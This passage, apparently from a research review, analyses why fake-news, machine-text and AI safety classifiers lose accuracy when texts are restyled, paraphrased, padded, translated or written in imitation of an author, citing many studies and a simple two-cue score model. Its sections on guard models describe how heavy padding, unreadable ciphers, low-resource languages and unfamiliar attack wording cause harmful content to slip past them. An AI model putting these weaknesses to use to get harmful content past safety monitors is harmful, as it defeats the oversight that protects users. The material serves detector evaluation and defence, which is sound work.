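Llama 3's accuracy on LUN fell from 86.9% to 37.1% under attack. The true positive rate (TPR) must have been at least 73.8% before the attack and at most 74.2% under it. The TPR could therefore have stayed at 74% while the false positive rate (FPR) rose from almost zero to almost 100%. Such an extreme split is unlikely, but the overall accuracies can't rule it out. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they would need the errors for each class to settle this.

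They also note that all the rewrites came from GPT-3.5, whose sensational prose may be unusually uniform. They add that they ran no control task, such as asking the models to identify the topic of the same rewrites, so the sensational versions might make these models worse at any task.

### Writing assistants on phones and in office software

Consumer software now offers this rewriting at the press of a button, so it doesn't need a specially written instruction. In *No Innocence in Styling*, Soumik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) put articles from the ISOT fake-news dataset through the writing tools in Apple Intelligence and Microsoft Copilot, and through three open models given the same four modes. They then tested six classifiers on the results. Five were trained on the task (four encoders and Flan-T5, a small Google language model), and the sixth was GPT-4o with only a prompt.

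Each cell of the table shows the average share of fake articles that the six classifiers labelled real, followed by an entailment score. This score is a separate model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely one version of the text is to follow from the other. It is a rough check that the meaning stayed the same.

| Rewriting tool | Rewrite | Professional | Friendly | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
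| Microsoft Copilot | 38% / 0.95 | 68% / 0.92 | 52% / 0.90 | 44% / 0.85 |
| Apple Intelligence | 34% / 0.94 | 62% / 0.90 | 48% / 0.88 | 40% / 0.83 |
| Qwen, 30B | 28% / 0.92 | 55% / 0.86 | 42% / 0.84 | 32% / 0.78 |
| Mistral, 7B | 39% / 0.71 | 42% / 0.67 | 47% / 0.35 | 42% / 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 42% / 0.47 | 44% / 0.40 | 47% / 0.22 | 42% / 0.37 |

After Copilot rewrote fake articles in its professional mode, the classifiers' average true positive rate was only 32%. If they had flagged more than 64% of the original fake articles, the rewriting cut detection by more than half. Soumik and colleagues call these figures label flips, but their formula compares each verdict with the article's true label, not with the verdict on the original. It therefore also counts fake articles that a classifier had already missed before the rewriting, so the rewriting reduced detection by less than the table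 suggests.

Comparing the modes is more informative, since errors on the originals affect every mode about equally. "Rewrite" is close to a plain paraphrase, so it serves as a control. With Copilot, Apple Intelligence and Qwen, the error rate was 27–30 points higher in professional mode than in rewrite mode, while entailment was only 0.03 to 0.06 lower. The change of register evidently hurt detection much more than the rewording did.

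The results for Mistral and Llama are harder to interpret. Their entailment scores were much lower, down to 0.22 for Llama's friendly mode, so many of their rewrites may no longer contain the false story. Even a high score doesn't guarantee that the false claim survived.

Emotional language is probably one of the cues that the professional mode removes. In a separate experiment on tweets, Soumik and colleagues found that Copilot's professional mode reduced the accuracy of emotion classifiers by 54%, its friendly mode by 52% and its rewrite mode by 32%. These three modes rank in the same order for fake-news errors. The concise mode reduced emotion classifiers' accuracy the least, by 22%, but caused more fake-news errors than the rewrite mode, possibly because the shortened articles lost other cues or part of the false claim.

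These results seem to contradict those of Singh and colleagues, who found that objective and neutral tones did little harm. One possible reason is that Soumik and colleagues describe only fake articles that passed as real, while Singh and colleagues restyled both real and fake articles. With both included, a sober tone could make a model miss more fake articles but raise fewer false alarms, with little change in overall accuracy or calibration. Training may also matter. Five of Soumik and colleagues' six classifiers learned from ISOT articles in their original style and could pick up the style of its fake news, whereas Singh and colleagues' models had not been trained on the datasets used to test them.

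### AI text that imitates an author

Commercial detectors of machine-written text are now very accurate on ordinary AI output. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) found that the best of them, Pangram, had false positive and false negative rates of essentially zero on medium-length and long passages, and made slightly more errors on short ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested whether this accuracy holds when a model imitates a particular writer. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. For each author, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read five passages and wrote a new one in the same style. Each model then wrote a second passage on the same topic from a short, plain request. This gave 297 imitations and 297 plain passages. Epoch AI ran the detector versions available in June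 2026 at their default settings.

| Type of text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writing, wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Plain AI text, missed | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Imitations, missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitations of fiction, missed | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitations of blogs, missed | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitations of scientific writing, missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

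The increase in misses is large, but the detectors still caught 82–90% of the imitations overall. The figures for Pangram and GPTZero depend on how one counts "mixed" verdicts, meaning part human and part AI. Epoch AI counted these as misses because none of the passages was mixed. Counting them as detections would lower Pangram's miss rate from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%.

All three detectors did worst on scientific writing. Scientific papers follow strict conventions, so human and machine versions may differ less, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation. Results also varied with the model that wrote the text. Pangram missed 20% of Gemini's imitations but 5% of those by each of the other two models. The worst result for any detector was on Gemini's imitations of scientific writing, where Pangram missed 16 of 33. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about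 33% to 65%, so Pangram may fail badly in this category, but the sample is too small to be sure.

*When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that some older detectors that rely on word probabilities do far worse when the style changes. When tested on imitations of famous authors, several rated the machine's text as more human than the author's own.

In both of these experiments, the models wrote new text in an author's style. Neither shows what happens when someone restyles existing AI-written text, and Epoch AI did not test paraphrasing tools.

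### Paraphrase and detectors that learn style

*PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) tested 11 machine-text detectors on texts that language models had paraphrased, including some texts paraphrased several times. The detectors performed fairly well when the original was AI-written but failed when it was human-written.

Part of the reason may be that an AI paraphrase of a human text stays close to its source. Zha and colleagues represented the meaning of each text as a vector and measured the distance between vectors, where 0 means they point in the same direction. The average distance was 0.068 between human texts and their AI paraphrases, compared with 0.214 between the paraphrases and text that a model had generated itself. After ten rounds of paraphrasing, the distance from the human originals had grown to only 0.134.

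It's debatable whether a detector makes an error when it labels a machine-paraphrased human text as human-written. A person supplied the ideas and a machine chose the words, so a teacher checking for AI-written essays and a publisher checking for stolen work might want different verdicts. The benchmark also draws on datasets of short texts, which are hard to classify even without paraphrasing. Fast-DetectGPT, a widely used statistical detector, had an AUROC of at most 0.79 on any of the benchmark's five tasks, though Gao and colleagues measured 0.99 for it on ordinary ChatGPT text.

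Another approach is to learn a representation of writing style and use it for detection. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, define style as whatever a paraphrase changes. They had Mistral 7B paraphrase about a million Reddit posts, then trained a small language model to reconstruct each original post from its paraphrase and two lists of numbers computed from the original, one for meaning and one for style. The encoder that produces the meaning list stays fixed during training, so the style encoder can help most by capturing what the paraphrase and the meaning list leave out, such as the writer's punctuation, sentence structure and word choice.

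To detect text from a particular language model, the method needs a few reference samples $x_1, \dots, x_k$ of that model's output. It averages their style representations $e(x_i)$ and scores a new text $x$ by its similarity to the average:

$$s(x) = \cos\Big(e(x),\ \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} e(x_i)\Big).$$

Rivera Soto and colleagues measured AUROC only at false positive rates up to 1%, scaled so that the weakest detectors scored 50. With five reference samples, their method, LUSR, scored 96, while the best earlier style representation scored 89. With one sample, LUSR scored 69, the same as Binoculars, a statistical detector that needs no samples. A fine-tuned Longformer classifier scored 58. All the language models and topics in this test were new to the style encoder.

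As they paraphrased more of the test texts with DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, every method they tested got worse. LUSR stayed above 90 even when most of the texts were paraphrases, but only when the reference samples included DIPPER paraphrases as well as unaltered output. It was substantially less robust with unaltered samples alone. This makes sense if a paraphrase replaces one model's style with another's, because the detector would then need an example of the second style to recognise it.

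So LUSR can work against a paraphraser that the operator knows about, which is weaker than working against paraphrase in general. The experiment compared LUSR only with other methods that use reference samples and did not run Binoculars or the Longformer on the paraphrased texts, so it doesn't measure how much more robust learned style representations are than ordinary detectors. Earlier work that Rivera Soto and colleagues cite did find such an advantage.

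A variant of LUSR needs no reference samples when it is used. It learns what machine writing looks like from a large collection and treats anything far from it as human. This variant showed the same mix of strengths. Its full AUROC was higher than the Longformer's on text from language models absent from the training data (97 versus 93), but lower on unfamiliar subject areas (91 versus 95).

The lower score on new subject areas may arise because these representations don't capture style alone. In *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift*, a survey of methods for identifying authors, Wang (2026) argues that no feature of style is inherently independent of topic. In one experiment the survey cites, the accuracy of a classifier that used three-character sequences fell from 100% to 44.6% when the training and test domains were swapped. LUSR's own results support the argument. Given a reference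 sentence and two candidates, one matching only its style and the other only its content, LUSR chose the style match only about 25% of the time. The best of the five representations compared did so 30% of the time, so even encoders built to capture style usually give more weight to content.

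## Why does detection collapse under one transform and survive another?

A classifier that relies mainly on how a text is written can lose nearly all its detections when the style changes, while one that relies mainly on what the text says loses few, even if both have the same baseline score. Transforms can change more than style, so a classifier that withstands a change of tone may still fail when someone pads, summarises or translates the text.

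### A model with two cues

Suppose a classifier's score $S$ is the sum of a content cue $c$, a style cue $s$ and random variation $\varepsilon$, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

$$S = c + s + \varepsilon.$$

Ordinary harmless texts have neither cue, so their scores average 0, and a threshold of $t = 2.33$ flags 1% of them. Harmful texts have an average score of $\mu = c + s$. The classifier flags one when $\mu + \varepsilon$ exceeds $t$, so its true-positive rate is

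$$\text{TPR} = P(\varepsilon > t - \mu) = \Phi(\mu - t),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The last step works because the normal distribution is symmetric.

Classifier A has a content cue of 3.5 and a style cue of 0.5, while Classifier B has a content cue of 1 and a style cue of 3. Both average 4.0 on harmful texts, so they look the same on the original test set.

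| Effect of the transform | A: mean score | A: TPR | B: mean score | B: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 95% | 4.00 | 95% |
| Removes half the style cue | 3.75 | 92% | 2.50 | 57% |
| Removes all of the style cue | 3.50 | 88% | 1.00 | 9% |

B's TPR of 9% is a collapse, but its AUROC is still 0.76. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless score is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance 2, so

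$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi(\mu/\sqrt{2}) = \Phi(0.71) = 0.76.$$

The harmful texts still tend to outscore the harmless ones, but few of them reach 2.33.

The style cue also causes false alarms. Harmless texts with B's full style cue score 3 on average, and B flags 75% of them. A flags only 3% of harmless texts with its own, much weaker style cue.

Detection falls slowly at first, then faster, as a transform removes more of the cue. Removing a fifth of B's style cue lowers its TPR by only 9 points, to 86%, because most harmful texts start well above the threshold. As the average score approaches the threshold, each further loss pushes more texts below it, and B's TPR drops below half its baseline once about 58% of the style cue is gone. Two transforms of fairly similar strength can therefore produce very different detection rates.

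The model leaves out a lot. Real scores are rarely normal, and some harmful texts depend on style far more than others. Cues can interact, as when a word is alarming only in certain phrases. A transform can also alter the content, add new cues or shift the scores of harmless texts. The values for A and B are made up, so the model can explain a pattern of losses but can't predict a particular product's TPR.

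### Seven causes of a loss

Each cause in the table changes a different part of the model. Several can act at once, but each has a sign that helps identify it.

| Cause | Change in the model | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| The training data reward a style cue | $s$ is large and $c$ small | Harmless texts in the same style raise false alarms |
| The training data lack the transform | Both cues shrink in the new form | Familiar transforms cause smaller losses than held-out ones |
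| The threshold is far in the tail | $t$ is high | AUROC stays high while TPR drops |
| A summary omits the harm | $c$ disappears from the text itself | Readers no longer find the text harmful |
| Padding dilutes the harm | $c$ and $s$ shrink together | Removing the padding restores detection |
| The classifier covers a language poorly | Both cues shrink, or harmless scores shift | Losses vary by language |
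| A cue reverses | $s$ becomes negative | AUROC falls below 0.5 |

### Cues and forms in the training data

A classifier learns whatever separates its labelled examples. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Style or Content?* by training RoBERTa encoders to classify style in parallel Bible translations and varying how much content the translations shared. When each style came with its own content, the classifiers relied partly on that content and did worse without it. Classifiers trained on the same content in every style transferred better.

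Safety classifiers face the opposite problem, because harmful examples often share a form. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to separate harmful prompts from ordinary instructions and questions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the test prompts with something harmless, keeping the grammar and length. The probes still flagged 63–92% of these prompts as harmful.

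To test whether sentence form caused the false alarms, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless versions from two of the datasets. The share that the probes flagged fell from 64–79% to 0–17%. The subject matter was harmless both times, so the form must explain most of the false alarms, much as it does for classifier B. GPT-4o's style could have contributed to the drop by making the paraphrases look more like the harmless training prompts. The experiment measures only false alarms, so it doesn't show how many harmful prompts the probes would miss after a paraphrase.

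The probes also reacted to individual words. They flagged 40–80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words in innocent ways. A paraphrase can remove such words without making a harmful text any safer.

A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84–100% accurate on the original datasets, so surface cues seem to be enough to do well on them. The probes may still learn more than that, and *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) gives a reason to think they do. It compared ways of predicting when a safety classifier's verdict conflicts with its operator's policy. Probes on the classifier's internal state caught 29–81% of the unsafe texts that the classifier had missed, while surface features of the text caught 7–56%. The probes were ahead by at least 21.6 points in all six comparisons.

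The data used to train safety systems contain many such cues. In one set of safety examples that *UNMASK* (2026) examined, responses containing an apology had about 25 times the odds of being preferred. The cue is often reliable because refusing a harmful request is usually the safe response, but a harmful answer can also start with an apology. The error analysis in *GLiGuard* (2026) found false alarms on figurative uses of words such as "punish" and on harmless requests that follow typical jailbreak openings. Many dedicated attack detectors also flag these harmless requests.

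Some false alarms may come from a story's subject rather than its style. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) found that some language models label real celebrity stories fake more often than real hard news. If the gossipy style were the cause, rewriting the stories to be less gossipy should have reduced these errors, but on 50 stories DeepSeek-V3.2's error rate stayed at 10% and GPT-5.2's rose from 22% to 32%. Only nine of GPT-5.2's labels changed, seven of them for the worse, so the rise could be chance. Style can still matter a great deal for other models, since Singh and colleagues found that sensational rewrites did far more damage than neutral ones.

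A classifier may also recognise harmful content in familiar forms but not in a form missing from its training data. In a word-counting classifier, unknown terms add nothing to the score, so every text made up entirely of unknown terms gets the same score, $\sigma(b)$, and the classifier flags either all of these texts or none. Guard models did almost the same with ciphers they apparently couldn't decode.

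The evidence is less clear for ordinary wording. Wang and colleagues trained probes on one harmful dataset and tested them on two others, where they flagged only 0–43% of the harmful prompts. Probes on larger models did no better, and those on the 70-billion-parameter Llama flagged at most 17%. But the datasets differ in topic as well as form, so the change in form may not be the only cause. Wu and colleagues' fake-news experiment isolates the cause better, because adding rewritten articles to the training data accounted for almost all of their detector's improvement on restyled articles.

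### Thresholds far in the tail

The same transform does more damage at a stricter threshold. The next table shows what happens to classifier B when only the threshold changes.

| FPR | Threshold | TPR on originals | TPR without half the style cue | TPR without any style cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 99.7% | 89% | 39% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 95% | 57% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 82% | 28% | 2% |

Losing half the style cue lowers B's TPR by 11 points at an FPR of 10% but by 54 points at an FPR of 0.1%. Anthropic allows an FPR of about 0.1% for its exchange classifier on ordinary conversations. The AUROC is the same in every row because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

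Real classifiers can also rank texts perfectly and still give useless verdicts. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of machine-text detection in Russian, included a baseline classifier that used only the source of each text. On new sources, its median AUROC was 1.00, but at a fixed threshold of 0.5 it labelled every human text as machine-written. The machine texts scored higher still, so a higher threshold would have separated the two groups.

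Changing the threshold can't always restore lost detection. It could have helped the general model that Biswas used as a judge, but not the dedicated detectors, which ranked hijack injections almost at random.

### Lost content

Summaries can remove the content cue itself, which reverses the ranking of the two classifiers in the model. If a summary removes half the content cue and leaves the style alone, A's TPR falls to 47%, while B's falls only to 88%. If it removes all the harmful content but keeps the tone, A flags 3% of the summaries and B flags 75%. These summaries are harmless, so B's high flag rate reflects false positives rather than robustness.

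Summarising can remove important details even when no one is trying to hide them. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) found that ordinary summarisers sometimes dropped the warning that a claim of authorisation was unverified. That warning could decide the verdict of a classifier that has to judge whether an action is authorised.

Style changes can alter content too. In *From Notepad AI to Social Media* (2026), rewriting hateful or toxic posts in a formal, casual, inspirational or humorous style changed the emotion label of 57–76% of them. Some of these label changes may be errors, since style can mislead an emotion classifier. But hostility is part of what makes a post hateful, so a rewrite that removes it may change whether the post should be flagged.

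### Padding

Padding leaves the harmful passage intact and surrounds it with harmless text. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed harmful texts in Wikipedia passages and tested 15 guard models and settings. The average true positive rate collapsed from 76% at about 250 words to 25% at about 32,000 words.

The loss could come from the length of the input or from the small share of harmful text in it. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues also tested inputs of the same lengths filled with repeated copies of the harmful text. TPR then fell from 85% to 67.5%, so length alone lowered TPR about a third as much as padding did.

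The guards differed widely. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard dropped from 84% to 69%, while WildGuard dropped from 86% to almost zero. Part of WildGuard's drop came from formatting, because about 40% of its outputs at the greatest length were unreadable and counted as errors.

Chen and colleagues then examined attention in six guards, meaning the weights that set how much each part of the input contributes to the model's next step. As the padding grew, the share of attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five, and the margin by which the guards scored "unsafe" above "safe" shrank with it. Removing everything but the harmful passage raised TPR from 48% to 70%. Keeping the same amount of random padding instead lowered it to 24%, so the improvement didn't come simply from a shorter input.

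Relying on content does not protect a probe against padding. If a probe averages its score over all tokens and half of them are neutral padding, the mean for both A and B drops from 4.0 to 2.0. At the same threshold and with the same spread of scores, both would flag only 37% of harmful texts. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) reports a similar weakness in general language models, which found fewer harmful sentences as the number of harmless ones around them increased.

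### Weak language coverage

Translation replaces nearly every word, so detection depends on whether the classifier has learned to connect the same meaning across languages. If poor language coverage in training causes the failures, detection should drop more in languages with less training data. Demirkiran and Ernstberger's benchmark is consistent with this, since the small agent guards changed more verdicts in Swahili and Amharic than in French.

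Poor coverage can also increase false alarms. The commercial text-safety service in *SITO* (2026) flagged 1.3% of harmless English texts and 4.3% of harmless Ukrainian ones. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be chance. If it is real, the Ukrainian texts would need to score only about half a standard deviation higher than the English ones to produce it, because the threshold is far in the tail of harmless texts' scores.

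### Cues that reverse

When a transform only removes a cue, AUROC falls towards 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the texts the detector should flag now tend to score lower than the others, so at least one cue favors the wrong class.

Gao and colleagues found such reversals with StyloBench, their benchmark of machine-written imitations. For the literary part, they trained three small models on the works of seven authors, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain, and had the models continue passages from those works. For the blog part, four larger models imitated bloggers from a few sample posts. The table shows the AUROC of four of the seven detectors they tested. Each range spans the scores across the models that wrote the imitations.

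| Detector | Ordinary ChatGPT text | Blog imitations | Literary imitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.99 | 0.58–0.99 | 0.09–0.33 |
| Log-Likelihood | 0.94 | 0.42–0.95 | 0.09–0.37 |
| Lastde | 0.97 | 0.07–0.93 | 0.63–0.70 |
| Entropy | 0.26 | 0.13–0.63 | 0.52–0.76 |

In the two-cue model, an AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to an average score of about 3.3, and Fast-DetectGPT's worst result of 0.09 corresponds to about −1.9. A threshold that flagged 1% of human texts would miss nearly all of these imitations, but reversing every verdict would give an AUROC of 0.91.

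The seven detectors use statistics such as how predictable each word is. Gao and colleagues link the reversal to the variety of the text. Machine writing is usually less varied than human writing, but the imitations could be more varied and less coherent than the originals. A detector that treats low variety as a sign of machine writing then rates the originals as more machine-like than the imitations. The Entropy detector did worse than guessing on ordinary AI text but improved on the literary imitations.

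To find the reversed feature, Gao and colleagues looked at the activations of GPT-2, a small older language model. Let $\mathbf{v}_G$ be the difference between the activations of a machine text and a human text in ordinary writing, and $\mathbf{v}_S$ the same difference in imitated writing. They searched for the direction $\mathbf{w}$, with length 1, that minimises

$$\sum_i (\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{v}_{G,i})(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{v}_{S,i}).$$

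A product is negative when machine text lies on one side of human text in ordinary writing and on the other side in imitations. Across 45 subsets of the data, the gap between human and machine texts along this direction was closely related to AUROC. The rank correlations had absolute values of 0.77 to 0.87 for six detectors and about 0.6, with the opposite sign, for Entropy.

They also shuffled the words of human texts to create test sets that differed mainly in this feature. How well a detector separated those sets correlated with how much performance it lost on imitations, and the correlation was above 0.7 in 78 of 100 runs. But each correlation covers only seven detectors, and Entropy, the only one that improved, may account for much of the relationship.

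The imitation may not be the only cause of the reversal, because the literary texts also came from much smaller models than ChatGPT. Imitation does not always cause a reversal, either. The commercial detectors in Epoch AI's test still caught most imitations, and Fast-DetectGPT stayed at 0.99 on one large model's blog imitations.

### Measuring style and content separately

The two-cue model assumes that a rewrite can remove style and leave the content mostly intact. In *ECHO*, Wang and Luo (2026) measured this in a different task, matching an anonymous peer review to the reviewer's own paper. They compared each review with a median of 414 candidate papers and the authors' replies to reviewers. The content features measure shared topics and technical terms, and the style features include punctuation, sentence structure and small words such as pronouns. An AI model then rewrote the reviews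 in neutral academic English, either lightly or heavily.

| Version of the review | Content information | Style information | Correct paper in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.12 bits | 0.43 bits | 63.4% |
| Light rewrite | 1.12 bits | 0.37 bits | 56.7% |
| Heavy rewrite | 1.09 bits | 0.17 bits | 49.7% |

Heavy rewriting of peer reviews removed about 60% of the style information but only 3% of the content information, which is close to the separation of style and content assumed in the model. The separation may be less clean in other kinds of text, because peer reviews contain many technical terms that a rewriter has to keep. Also, one of the style measures uses the unmasked text, so it may include some information about the topic.

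The drop in matches is larger than the loss of information suggests. On the original reviews, a content-only version of the method put the correct paper in the top ten 59.4% of the time. After heavy rewriting, the combined method did so only 49.7% of the time, though the content information had barely changed. Wang and Luo left the method unchanged, so it still gave weight to style features that had become unreliable. The rewriting may also have skewed the final ranking, which a language model produces. Either way, including an unreliable cue can give worse results than leaving it out, and the two-cue model doesn't account for this.

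Cues can also lie in the structure of a text, such as the order of its points and the kind of evidence it gives. Madler (2026) tested this in *SlopShape* on company blog posts written before ChatGPT and on AI versions of the same posts. A language model answered 203 multiple-choice questions about each post, 176 on structure and 27 on style. The AI models then reworded their own posts but kept the claims and facts.

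| Features | Macro-F1, original posts | Macro-F1, reworded posts | AI posts missed, of 1,450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 97.0 | 96.1 | 9 → 18 |
| Style | 88.1 | 87.1 | 8 → 19 |
| Both | 98.0 | 97.3 | 3 → 10 |

Structure features worked better for detection than style features, but they were hardly more robust, since both sets lost about one point after rewording. The rewording probably changed the features too little to show which set is more robust. In a check of 20 posts, 16.0% of the language model's answers changed after rewording, but 10.9% changed when it scored the same text twice. The style features also describe broad habits, such as the complexity of most sentences, which a model may keep when it rewords its own post.

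Madler argues that word-based detectors are more fragile but reports no results for them on the reworded posts. The fine-tuned encoder scored 100 on the originals, so the experiment doesn't show that detection based on structure would overtake it after rewording. The paper discloses that Madler runs a company selling a product that makes web pages more visible in AI search.

Rewriting can't affect evidence outside the text. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared two detectors of automated Twitter accounts. The account detector used details of the account, such as its age and number of followers, and the text detector used surface features of its profile and one post. A program then edited the bots' posts to resemble human ones in features such as the number of links and hashtags. The text detector's AUROC fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the account detector's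 stayed at 0.981.

That stability was guaranteed, because none of the account features depends on the post. Their success at identifying bots without it is more informative. However, the data are from 2017–18, when bots almost never had verified accounts, and a platform that sells verification can't rely on that cue. The editing program also followed fixed rules, so the study doesn't measure the effect of rewriting by a language model.

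In a more extreme test, Katyal replaced the bots' text features with values drawn from human accounts, and the AUROC fell to 0.466. Katyal calls this well below chance, but with 730 test accounts the standard error is about 0.02, so the result is compatible with chance (0.5). The cue disappeared, as one would expect, but it did not clearly reverse, whereas in StyloBench it did.

### Predictions for each classifier and transform

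The table's predictions combine the seven causes with what is known about each kind of classifier. Most of the evidence predates the predictions, so agreement between the two shows that the explanation fits the evidence but doesn't independently test it.

| Classifier | Transform | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | Paraphrase | Most flips near the threshold | Confirmed for most guards tested |
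| Guard model | Unusual style | More false alarms on harmless text | Confirmed in all six guards tested |
| Guard model | Heavy padding | Collapse | Confirmed on average, with large differences between guards |
| Guard model | Cipher it can't read | Flags nearly all texts or nearly none | Confirmed for most guards |
| Guard model | Summary | Little loss if the harmful detail remains prominent | No direct test |
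| Agent guard | Reworded request, same action | Little loss | Confirmed |
| Agent guard | Translated request, same action | More changes in poorly covered languages | Confirmed for small guards |
| Attack detector | Unfamiliar attack wording | Large loss | Partly confirmed, but the attacks also differed in kind |
| Probe | Harmless content in the form of harmful prompts | Many false alarms | Confirmed |
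| Trained fake-news detector | Sober fake news and sensational real news | Large loss where labels follow style | Confirmed, with the largest losses on LUN |
| LLM judge not trained on the dataset | The same changes to news | Smaller loss than for trained detectors | Mostly contradicted |
| Statistical machine-text detector | Close imitation of an author | Possible reversal | Confirmed for several detectors |
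| Account-history detector | Any rewriting of posts | No change | True by design |

The agent guards' stability fits the explanation, because rewording the user's request doesn't remove the evidence in the proposed action, just as editing a post doesn't change the account's history.

The prediction for LLM judges failed because a model can associate style with falsehood without being trained on a particular dataset. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2 lost more performance than the fine-tuned encoders on all three news datasets, and GPT-3.5 lost more on two. Both probably learned from their general training data that sensational writing is often unreliable. These models are old, and GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 changed little on entertainment news, which suggests that newer judges may depend less on style. But those tests used only real stories, so they don't show whether the newer judges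 would catch a false story written in a sober style.

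## Can training or preprocessing make detection survive rewriting?

Researchers have tried to make detection survive rewriting by training the classifier on rewritten texts or by having a language model put every text into a neutral style before classification. Training usually works well against the kinds of rewriting it includes, but less reliably against others. Neutral rewriting takes time and can remove evidence the classifier needs.

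### One target score for a set of paraphrases

Wu and colleagues trained their fake-news detector to give sober and sensational versions of an article the same verdict. Pinneri and Louizos apply this idea, called consistency training, to guard models, and their version needs no labels. A language model writes several paraphrases of a chatbot's answer, and the guard gives each version a score $p_i$ from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). The method turns the $n$ scores into one target $\hat p$ and adjusts the guard to reduce the average distance from it:

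$$\mathcal{L} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat p|.$$

This is an L1 loss, which grows in proportion to the distance. Training changes only a small set of added weights, so it can run on a single graphics card.

The choice of target score matters a great deal. Suppose a guard gives five versions of a hateful answer the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.40 and 0.90. The one high score pulls their mean up to 0.31. Training towards the mean would raise three of the five scores and move the answer out of the "confidently unsafe" group, which ends at 0.25.

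When Pinneri and Louizos used the mean, scores did drift towards "safe", and some guards no longer confidently rated any answer unsafe. Few verdicts flipped, but accuracy fell slightly on BeaverTails, a benchmark of human-labelled chatbot answers. The median is less sensitive to outliers (it is 0.12 in the example), but it lowered accuracy by about as much.

Their own target depends on the skew of the scores. The method converts the scores to log-odds, finds the quartiles $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$, and computes

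$$B = \frac{Q_3 + Q_1 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1}.$$

If $B$ is clearly positive, the scores have a long tail on the safe side, and the target is the 25th percentile. The target is the 75th percentile if $B$ is clearly negative and the 40th if the scores are roughly symmetrical. In the example, $B$ is 0.77 and the target is 0.10.

This target follows the majority of the scores, even when the majority is wrong. If a guard rates four versions of a hateful answer safe and one unsafe, the target is a "safe" score whichever percentile the method uses. Training then pushes the guard's one correct score toward "safe".

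The average flip rate fell by 45–81% across the six guards. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by 1.2 to 3.3 points in five of them and fell by 0.1 in the other, so the guards became more consistent with little or no loss of accuracy. The smaller ShieldGemma had the largest drop in flips but was still inaccurate, scoring 48% before training and 49% after it. Calibration improved for the Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models but got worse for both Granite Guardians.

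### Does the improvement carry over to unseen styles?

Pinneri and Louizos also tested the trained guards on the four exaggerated styles from their harder test, none of which were used in training. The table shows flip rates before and after training, grouped by the guard's verdict on the original answer.

| Guard model | First rated unsafe | Ambiguous | First rated safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 58.3% → 37.0% | 84.2% → 74.6% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
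| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 84.9% → 27.3% | 91.3% → 82.3% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 20.0% → 16.7% | 68.9% → 72.0% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 27.3% → 16.7% | 88.1% → 78.4% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 42.3% → 18.2% | 84.4% → 56.0% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 54.6% → 25.0% | 90.7% → 56.3% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

Label flips on answers first rated unsafe fell for all six guards. Flips on answers first rated safe fell for three guards and rose for the other three. Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the gains generalise, which is fair for ShieldGemma and the smaller Granite Guardian but not for the other four.

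The increase in flips among safe answers could outweigh the decrease among unsafe ones, because most answers probably start out rated safe. If the larger Llama Guard rated 980 answers safe and 20 unsafe, its figures would mean about 35 more flips among the safe answers and four fewer among the unsafe ones. Some of the extra flips may be correct detections.

The changes are hard to interpret for two other reasons. Each guard's own scores decide which group an answer belongs to, so training changes the groups as well as the flips, and the figures before and after training partly describe different answers. Some groups may also be tiny. The larger Granite Guardian's drop from 20.0% to 16.7% could mean that one of five answers flipped before training and one of six flipped after.

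The loss also falls as scores get closer together, even if they are on opposite sides of the threshold. In one published example, the larger Llama Guard 3 scored an answer 0.21 and its restyled version 0.85. After training, the scores were 0.56 and 0.44. The gap had shrunk from 0.64 to 0.12, but both verdicts had flipped, so they still disagreed.

### Familiar and held-out rewrites

Armstrong's *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026), a study from outside safety, compares familiar and held-out rewrites more directly. Armstrong trained classifiers to identify which of seven language models had written a passage about financial risk. Style is probably most of the evidence in this task, so the task is a hard test of robustness to rewriting.

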